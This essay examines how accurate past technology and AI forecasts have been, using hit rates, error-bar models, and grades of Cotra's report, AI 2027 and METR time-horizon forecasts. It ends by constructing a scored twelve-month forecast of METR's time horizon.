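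Many of the forecasts missed because they got the date wrong. Mullins's analysis of dates includes 236 events that eventually happened, so more than half of the 435 forecasts would have been correct if timing were ignored. A forecaster who thinks a technology is about ten years away should therefore be much more confident that it will arrive eventually than that it will arrive in 7 to 13 years.

Kott and Perconti (2018) give the most favourable verdict. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, they call the accuracy of military forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 "respectably high". They published two years before the forecasts came due, so they had to judge some of them early.

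### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Arb Research, a consultancy, graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study and chose the three because they were famous for their fiction rather than for being right about the future. Arb searched 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of the total, and marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

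| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

The three together got 44% right. Counting every ambiguous prediction as wrong lowers this to 37%, and counting them all as right raises it to 52%.

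Karnofsky thinks this record is fine for people who were mostly making off-the-cuff guesses. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Karnofsky argues that people who work harder on their forecasts and state probabilities should do better. He also argues that past forecasters' overconfidence doesn't mean they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

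Dan Luu is much harsher, giving hit rates of 10% for Patrick Dixon, 7% for Ray Kurzweil and 3% for Michio Kaku, all from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Predictions by the others on the list were too few, too vague or too distant to score properly. Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied a few big ideas to every subject, knew little about the details and didn't learn from their mistakes.

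In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that rate was steady or falling. Kurzweil's forecast therefore started from the wrong rate and assumed an acceleration that the data didn't show.

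Luu found better records among people with deep knowledge of their field, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who was right 50% of the time. This conflicts with Wise's finding that expertise hardly mattered. But Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, which he acknowledges could bias the results, so the comparison is weak evidence that expertise helps.

### Why the hit rates differ so much

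A forecast's score can depend more on who grades it than on who made it. An article by Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 86% accuracy on a list of predictions from Wikipedia, while Luu graded the same list at 7%. Karnofsky summarises other assessments, of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, which found about as many true as false for 2009 but almost three times as many false as true for 2019. Assessments of Heinlein's forecasts for 2000 also differ. A critic found them laughably inaccurate, but *Robert Heinlein's famous predictions*, written in reply, calls them "both bold and accurate".

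Vague wording lets people disagree about whether a forecast came true. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites a 1964 RAND report, which forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can grade that without deciding how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. The same report predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Mullins's team could check only 22% of its 435 forecasts without interpretation.

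Graders also know what happened, which affects how they read a prediction. Gavin Leech, who worked on the Arb study, "very often smirked at a claim" before realising that it had come true under a different name. Hindsight can also help a forecaster, if a grader stretches a loose phrase to fit a later invention. It affects judgments of difficulty too, because a prediction that came true can seem obvious afterwards. Arb's scorers had to estimate, decades later, how far each prediction had departed from the conventional wisdom of its time.

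A hit rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions and for betting against people who had made bad ones. Karnofsky cites two retrospectives that found forecasts to be 76% and 37% accurate overall, and he finds the numbers hard to interpret without knowing how challenging the predictions were. Comparing each forecast with a simple rule or a poll from the same date would be one solution, but Open Philanthropy found that such baselines are often unavailable.

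People also tend to remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong. Open Philanthropy notes that most arguments for or against long-range forecasting rely on a few such successes or failures. Karnofsky and Luu tried to avoid this bias by choosing forecasters for other reasons, but even a fair choice of forecasters leaves few usable predictions. Of the 389 predictions that Arb marked as correct or incorrect, only 18 were difficult, concerned technology itself and had a definite date. Eleven of those were correct, but a sample of 18 is too small to distinguish a true hit rate of 40% from one of 80%.

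Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so graders can't check whether the forecasters were too confident or not confident enough. The record of judgments therefore supports a rough starting estimate of a 35–45% chance that a specific, dated prediction about technology will come true, but not a precise error bar.

### Putting error bars on a trend

The tests on costs allow more precision. Farmer and Lafond assume that the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shocks are permanent, so each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. A forecaster estimates the constant amount from $m$ past yearly changes and uses it to predict the cost $\tau$ years ahead.

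The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. Future shocks add up, and since each has variance $\sigma^2$, they contribute $\sigma^2\tau$. The estimated pace is also slightly off. As an average of $m$ noisy changes, it has variance $\sigma^2/m$, and the error repeats in every year of the forecast, which multiplies the variance by $\tau^2$. Together these give

$$\text{error variance} \approx \sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

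If $\sigma = 0.3$, $m = 6$ and $\tau = 3$, the variance is $0.09 \times 4.5 = 0.405$, so one standard deviation is 0.64 on the log scale. Since $e^{0.64} \approx 1.9$, the one-standard-deviation range runs from the forecast divided by 1.9 to the forecast multiplied by 1.9. A central forecast of 100 therefore has a range of 53 to 189, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it.

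The two parts of the formula are equal when $\tau = m$. So if a forecast extends further ahead than its data go back, uncertainty about the true pace is the main limit on its accuracy, even if that pace never changes.

These error bars are still too narrow, for two reasons. Forecasters usually have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few yearly changes, which multiplies the expected squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$, or 1.67 in the example. Farmer and Lafond also found that actual squared errors were about twice as large as this model predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. With both corrections, the factor of 1.9 becomes 3.2.

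The same calculation applies to the earlier forecast that METR's time horizon would reach 272 hours in November 2027. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $m$ is 6, the plain formula gives a range of 197 to 376 hours, and the corrected one gives 150 to 492. But 0.3 is an assumption and may be too low. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were noisier, with $\sigma$ equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly log change. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with a yearly log change of 0.84. A doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a yearly log change of 2.3, far outside the range of their data.

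This link between speed and noise also makes it possible to estimate errors in dates. An error on the log scale equals that error divided by the yearly log change, in years. For a fast technology, $\sigma$ divided by the yearly change is about 0.76, so the date error is roughly

$$0.76\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m} \text{ years}$$

With $m = 6$, this is 1.6 years for an event three years away on the trend and 3.9 years for one ten years away. Doubling the squared error to match the real forecasts raises these figures to 2.3 and 5.5 years. Faster progress thus doesn't necessarily make dates more certain.

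### When the trend itself changes

The formula treats the latest measurement as the true starting point, but AI capabilities are harder to measure than costs usually are. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard deviation of a factor of 1.9. This uncertainty in the starting point is as large as the entire three-year error in the example. Measurement errors also make the yearly changes look noisier, so $\sigma$ may already include part of this uncertainty, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that it includes all of it.

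A change in the underlying pace matters much more. The formula assumes that the pace is constant but hard to estimate. Farmer and Lafond's historical data include trends that broke, and those breaks contributed to the errors they measured. They conclude that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. But they didn't model the breaks, and they note that if the pace varies, squared errors can grow faster than $\tau^2$.

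Suppose the pace in the example changes each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a three-year forecast, a change in the first year affects all three years, a change in the second affects two, and a change in the third affects one. Together, these changes add $0.04 \times (3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2) = 0.56$ to the variance, more than the original 0.405. The next table gives one standard deviation as a factor above or below the forecast, again for $\sigma = 0.3$ and $m = 6$.

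| Years ahead | Plain formula | With the two corrections | Plain formula with a drifting pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 17 | 68 |

Drift makes little difference to a one-year forecast but makes a ten-year forecast almost useless. The size of the drift is also the hardest number to estimate, because a short series with a steady pace can't show how often the pace changes.

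A single break in the trend can have an equally large effect. If the time horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 at the start of a three-year forecast, the old trend would underestimate the final time horizon by a factor of 29. Under the plain formula with the example's values, that error is more than five standard deviations and should occur less than once in a million forecasts. AI forecasters have already seen a change of about that size, so they need to estimate the chance of another one separately.

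## Scoring AI forecasts and writing one that can be scored

AI forecasters have a short record, but enough of their dated, numerical forecasts can now be checked to give an idea of the size and direction of their errors.

### The biological-anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known long-range AI forecast of its time, the biological-anchors report. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, using several biological comparisons, such as the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, and her median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, mostly because of further thought and discussion rather than new events.

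Nobody can score those dates yet, but one of the inputs already looks badly wrong. Cotra had only one study to help her estimate how fast algorithms would improve. It found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a doubling every two to three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of about eight months for language models.

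A doubling time of 2.5 years makes algorithms 16 times more efficient in a decade, while one of eight months makes them about 33,000 times more efficient. At the slower pace, reaching the larger gain would take another 27 years. Even the original 16-month doubling time gives only a 180-fold gain in a decade, so rounding down wasn't the main problem. The eight-month estimate is uncertain, since much of the measured gain may depend on growing compute. Still, an error in the doubling time can easily move the final date by decades.

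Some critics suspect that Cotra might have adjusted other inputs if this one had been right, because a much earlier date would have seemed disreputable in 2020. Outsiders can't settle this, and the evidence they have is mixed. The lack of other studies counts against the suspicion, because it left her little choice about this input. But her 2022 revision changed several other parts of the model, so she could have reached an earlier date without changing her assumptions about algorithms.

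### Surveys and tournaments

Large surveys of researchers have also moved towards earlier dates. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. We don't yet know the true date, but a 13-year shift in about a year suggests that at least the first answer deserved little confidence. The wording of the question affected the answer even more than the survey year did. In 2023 the same researchers put the automation of all *occupations* at 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

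Short-range tournaments are easier to grade. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the forecasting company Hypermind to predict the best scores on two benchmarks as of mid-2022. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU again the following year, when AI experts who had registered numerical forecasts did better than generalists.

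In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey with 421 respondents, most of them fairly junior people in AI who expected rapid progress:

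| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
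| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

The benchmark results overstate some respondents' forecasting skill because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 72%, so people who answered after the announcement had much less left to predict. Cotra answered before it and still came third.

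The revenue question had a different flaw, an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI component dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the old data explain only a small part of the miss.

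Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. An accurate forecast of next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster's timeline for human-level AI is right. Forecasters who expect the same scores can still disagree about how much benchmarks matter.

*2025 in AI predictions* found that public predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, but notes that people who publish striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect rapid progress. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions a year later. Of 69 made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. Its hit rate of 48% is a little above the 35–45% typical of older technology forecasts, though its authors choose the questions and do the grading.

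### AI 2027 against 2025 and 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, helped attract readers to *AI 2027*. *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader could mistake the old scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. This favorable assessment comes from an announcement of the sequel and includes no score.

*AI 2027* had more numbers to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, including that agents for personal errands would struggle to find users while coding agents spread quickly.

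The accuracy of the individual predictions varied a lot. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October instead of June, as predicted in the scenario. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Estimated gains in the speed of AI research were behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial gains.

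The 65% also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The authors prefer to average by category because they are more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve than about how much there will be.

The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on whether one scores the published curve or the April 2025 model. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that GPT-5's horizon at an 80% success rate was 25 minutes, while an *AI 2027* curve showed four hours by the end of the year. AI Futures Project later reported that the curve it had first shared contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the model.

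At 65% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario placed 21 and 32 months after its publication would come after about 32 and 49 months. The takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence would then move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect slower growth in computing power and staff, so they push the takeoff back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

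The markers for the end of 2026 conflict. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by then. Mowshowitz reads METR's finding of roughly doubled progress at Anthropic as several months ahead of schedule. But the two numbers measure different things, and METR concludes only that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Under the earlier assumptions about effective compute, AI would have made software progress about 2.7 times as fast if it caused all of the acceleration, and 1.8 times as fast if it caused half. So if METR's central estimate is right, the speed-up is at least close to the scenario's 1.9 and Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, but the reading fails if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

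The time horizon is far behind a central *AI 2027* trajectory, which put it at about three working weeks by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate. METR's best figure of 27 hours is for a 50% success rate. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the comparable figure is between five and six hours, more than four doublings short. Harder tasks in the new suite may explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it they would have to reduce the measured horizon by a factor of 22.

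Naam finds an even larger gap for real work. At 80% success, the horizons in the original scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own staff's work and 114 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap arises because the *AI 2027* model forecast performance on METR-style coding tasks, which are much tidier than the work inside those companies. The comparison is therefore a better criticism of people who read the scenario's horizons as a forecast of what AI can do in an office than of the model itself.

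### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of almost five hours. Cotra extrapolated the trend since 2019 to get somewhat less than 20 hours, then raised this to 24 because she thought recent growth might have been faster.

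Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so one more doubling in ten months would reach 24 hours. She now guessed that by the end of the year the horizon would pass 100 hours on software tasks like those in METR's suite, if it could be measured.

In November Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours for public models. That is 0.17 doublings above Cotra's January median and well inside her range, but almost two doublings below her March guess. Unless METR reports more than about 49 hours before the end of December, her January median will have been closer, in doublings, than the March guess that replaced it.

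This result is less impressive than it seems because METR used a new task suite. The old suite would probably have given a much higher number, since its trend pointed to nearly 70 hours. The result still counts, because in January Cotra had expected METR to add tasks and change their mix, and she accepted whatever figure METR reported.

The growth rate is a fairer test of what Cotra believed. She forecast a rise from almost 5 hours to 24, which is fivefold in about a year. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would have been 2.7 hours a year earlier. On this rough calculation, she started from a number that was too high for the new suite and then added too little growth. The two errors nearly cancelled, so her forecast of METR's published figure didn't fail, even though she probably underestimated the rate of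 progress.

Cotra's January range was also narrow. If it followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation was a factor of about 1.8. The measurement error for Opus 4.6 was a factor of 1.9, so the range left no room for uncertainty about progress itself. The same curve gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours, so in seven weeks she came to expect something she had almost ruled out. Either the January range was too narrow or she revised her forecast too far after one noisy measurement, and the November figure suggests some of both.

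Staff at METR were similarly accurate. In an informal poll, about a dozen of them gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours.

### Which way the errors run

Most forecasts of AI performance on well-defined tests have underestimated progress, and the largest errors came from people without a strong interest in AI. The errors have shrunk since 2022, perhaps because forecasters learned to expect fast progress. Cotra's other January forecasts also underestimated progress. She expected the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 in 2026, and it had reached 174 by November. She was also fairly confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That forecast looks clearly wrong given the proofs of autumn 2026, unless "from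 scratch" rules out any guidance from a mathematician.

Forecasts have more often been too fast in four kinds of case:

- **Scores near their ceiling.** Respondents expected SWE-bench Verified to approach 90% because benchmarks usually fill up quickly once scores start to climb. The last problems took longer.
- **Sudden gains from a known method.** ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, from much more reinforcement learning and larger training runs. GPT-5 managed 2 hours 17 minutes.
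- **Public reaction.** Concern about AI barely rose in 2025, although some respondents had expected fears about jobs to push it above 5%.
- **Work outside benchmarks.** AI systems do far worse on companies' internal tasks than their horizons suggest, and Hong found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Companies' own forecasts of broad ability belong near the last group. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance that Anthropic's prediction would come true at around 6%, and criticised Anthropic for giving no intermediate predictions that could be checked before then.

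Revenue is the main exception. It depends on adoption, but even enthusiasts underestimated it by half. People evidently pay for AI well before it can replace an employee, so forecasts about adoption don't all err in the same way. Forecasters should predict spending, public attention and the automation of whole jobs separately.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that expected AGI by 2027. It judged three to be on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, an outcome that depended more on companies and governments than on the technology.

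### A twelve-month forecast

The forecast below is for the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have reported for a public model by 20 November 2027. It starts from 27 hours and assigns a weight to each of five ways the year could go. The weights are illustrative judgments, and another forecaster could reasonably choose others.

If the doubling time returns to seven months, the horizon reaches $27 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 89$ hours. If it stays at 3.6 months, the result is 272 hours, as before. For the steepening curve, suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first $n$ doublings then take

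$$3.6 \times \frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9} = 36\,(1-0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

Setting this equal to 12 gives $n \approx 3.85$, and $27 \times 2^{3.85}$ is about 390 hours.

The fourth case is levelling off, in which growth nearly stops and the horizon rises by only half, to 40 hours. Under Lindy's Law, a trend that began in 2019 has an 11% chance of changing within a year, and one that began in September 2024 has a 32% chance. The forecast gives levelling off a 10% chance and the old seven-month pace a 20% chance, so the total chance of slower growth is 30%.

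The last case is a jump on top of the 3.6-month trend. The first reasoning models brought a one-off gain worth about ten months of progress at the earlier pace, when the horizon doubled every seven months. A gain of that size multiplies the horizon by 2.7, which would raise it from 272 hours to about 730. One such jump in almost eight years of data suggests a 13% chance per year. The forecast uses 10% because that gain may have been a change in the trend's slope instead.

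Each of these central values needs a spread. The earlier example put the one-year error of a trend at a factor of 1.4, and METR's measurement error for Opus 4.6 was a factor of 1.9. If the two are independent, they combine to a factor of about 2, or one doubling. The chance that METR's figure ends up below $x$ hours is then

$$F(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\Phi\big(\log_2(x/m_i)\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of each case, $m_i$ its central value and $\Phi$ the cumulative bell curve. The table works this out for 100 hours.

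| Case | Weight | Central value | Chance of ending below 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 10% | 40 hours | 91% |
| Seven-month doubling | 20% | 89 hours | 57% |
| 3.6-month doubling | 45% | 272 hours | 7% |
| Steepening | 15% | 390 hours | 2% |
| Jump | 10% | 730 hours | Under 1% |
| All five together | 100% | | 24% |

Repeating the sum for other values of $x$ gives the forecast's percentiles:

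| 10th | 25th | Median | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 100 hours | 230 hours | 440 hours | 780 hours |

The weighted average of the five central values is 276 hours, well above the median of 230, because the few highest values raise it. The median depends on the weights. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the 3.6-month case to the seven-month case lowers it to about 200 hours.

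### Fixing how the forecast resolves

The question needs rules for awkward outcomes, written before anyone knows the answer. In the 2025 survey, one question about the risk from AI persuasion was never resolved, because OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework. Another was resolved using a RE-Bench score that covered only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

The forecast is scored against METR's published time-horizon results. METR warns that it may delay measuring a model or skip it, so the forecast is about what METR publishes by the deadline, even if stronger models exist. Only publicly available models count.

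The choice of tasks matters most. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's figure for the same year is 27 hours. Both could be right, since they cover different kinds of work. The forecast therefore uses the November 2026 suite if METR still reports results on it, and otherwise the suite METR has named as its replacement. A replacement could shift the answer by half or more, so the forecaster has to accept that risk or exclude it in advance.

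METR may also run out of long tasks and report only that a horizon is "above 200 hours". The forecaster should then score only questions that this bound settles, such as whether the horizon passed 100 hours.

### Scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster really believes the chance is $q$, the expected score from stating $p$ is

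$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

The expected score has derivative $2(p-q)$, so it is lowest at $p = q$. A scoring rule like this, which rewards people for stating what they believe, is called proper.

METR's staff gave a 68% chance to passing 16 hours, which happened, and 29% to passing 32 hours, which hasn't so far. These forecasts score $0.32^2 = 0.10$ and $0.29^2 = 0.08$, both good. Respondents to the 2025 survey did worse on whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. Their median chances were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, for an average score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time.

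The forecast above gives a 76% chance of more than 100 hours. It will score 0.06 if that happens and 0.58 if it doesn't.

Percentiles need another rule. Let $z$ be the stated percentile and $y$ the outcome, both in doublings (the logarithm of hours to base 2), and let $\tau$ be 0.1 for the 10th percentile, 0.5 for the median and so on. The penalty is

$$\tau\,(y - z) \ \text{ if } y \ge z, \qquad (1-\tau)(z - y) \ \text{ if } y < z$$

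If a forecaster states 780 hours as the 90th percentile, the penalty per doubling is nine times as large when the result lands above that value as when it lands below. Since the result should land above it only one time in ten, forecasters again get the best expected score by stating the value they actually believe. The next table averages the penalty over the five percentiles, so lower scores are better. For comparison, it also scores a forecast based entirely on the 3.6-month trend, with the same spread of one doubling.

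| METR's figure in November 2027 | Combined forecast | 3.6-month trend alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| 89 hours | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 272 hours | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.71 | 0.67 |

The combined forecast scores a little worse if the trend continues, but gains more than that if growth slows. It also does slightly worse at 1,000 hours, because allowing for a slowdown lowered most of its percentiles. A forecaster who dislikes that should put more weight on the fast cases before the result is known.

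A single score is weak evidence of skill, so forecasters should keep a record of many scores and use it to correct later forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* looks at tournaments between AI forecasting systems, where 86% of the winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. Adjusting stated probabilities to fit past results improved the systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Among the winners, limiting how close a forecast could go to 0% or 100% was the practice most associated with a better result.

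The outcome should also change the weights for the following year. If METR reports 89 hours, the odds of the seven-month pace against the 3.6-month pace rise 3.7-fold, from 20:45 to about 73:45. If it reports 390 hours, the odds of steepening against steady 3.6-month growth rise only 1.14-fold, because their forecasts of 390 and 272 hours differ by about half a doubling, which is less than the measurement error. The steepening curve would be 3 times as high as the steady one after 18 months and 14 times as high after two years. By then it would have passed 37,000 hours, or about 18 years of full-time work, and METR would need tasks long enough to measure that.
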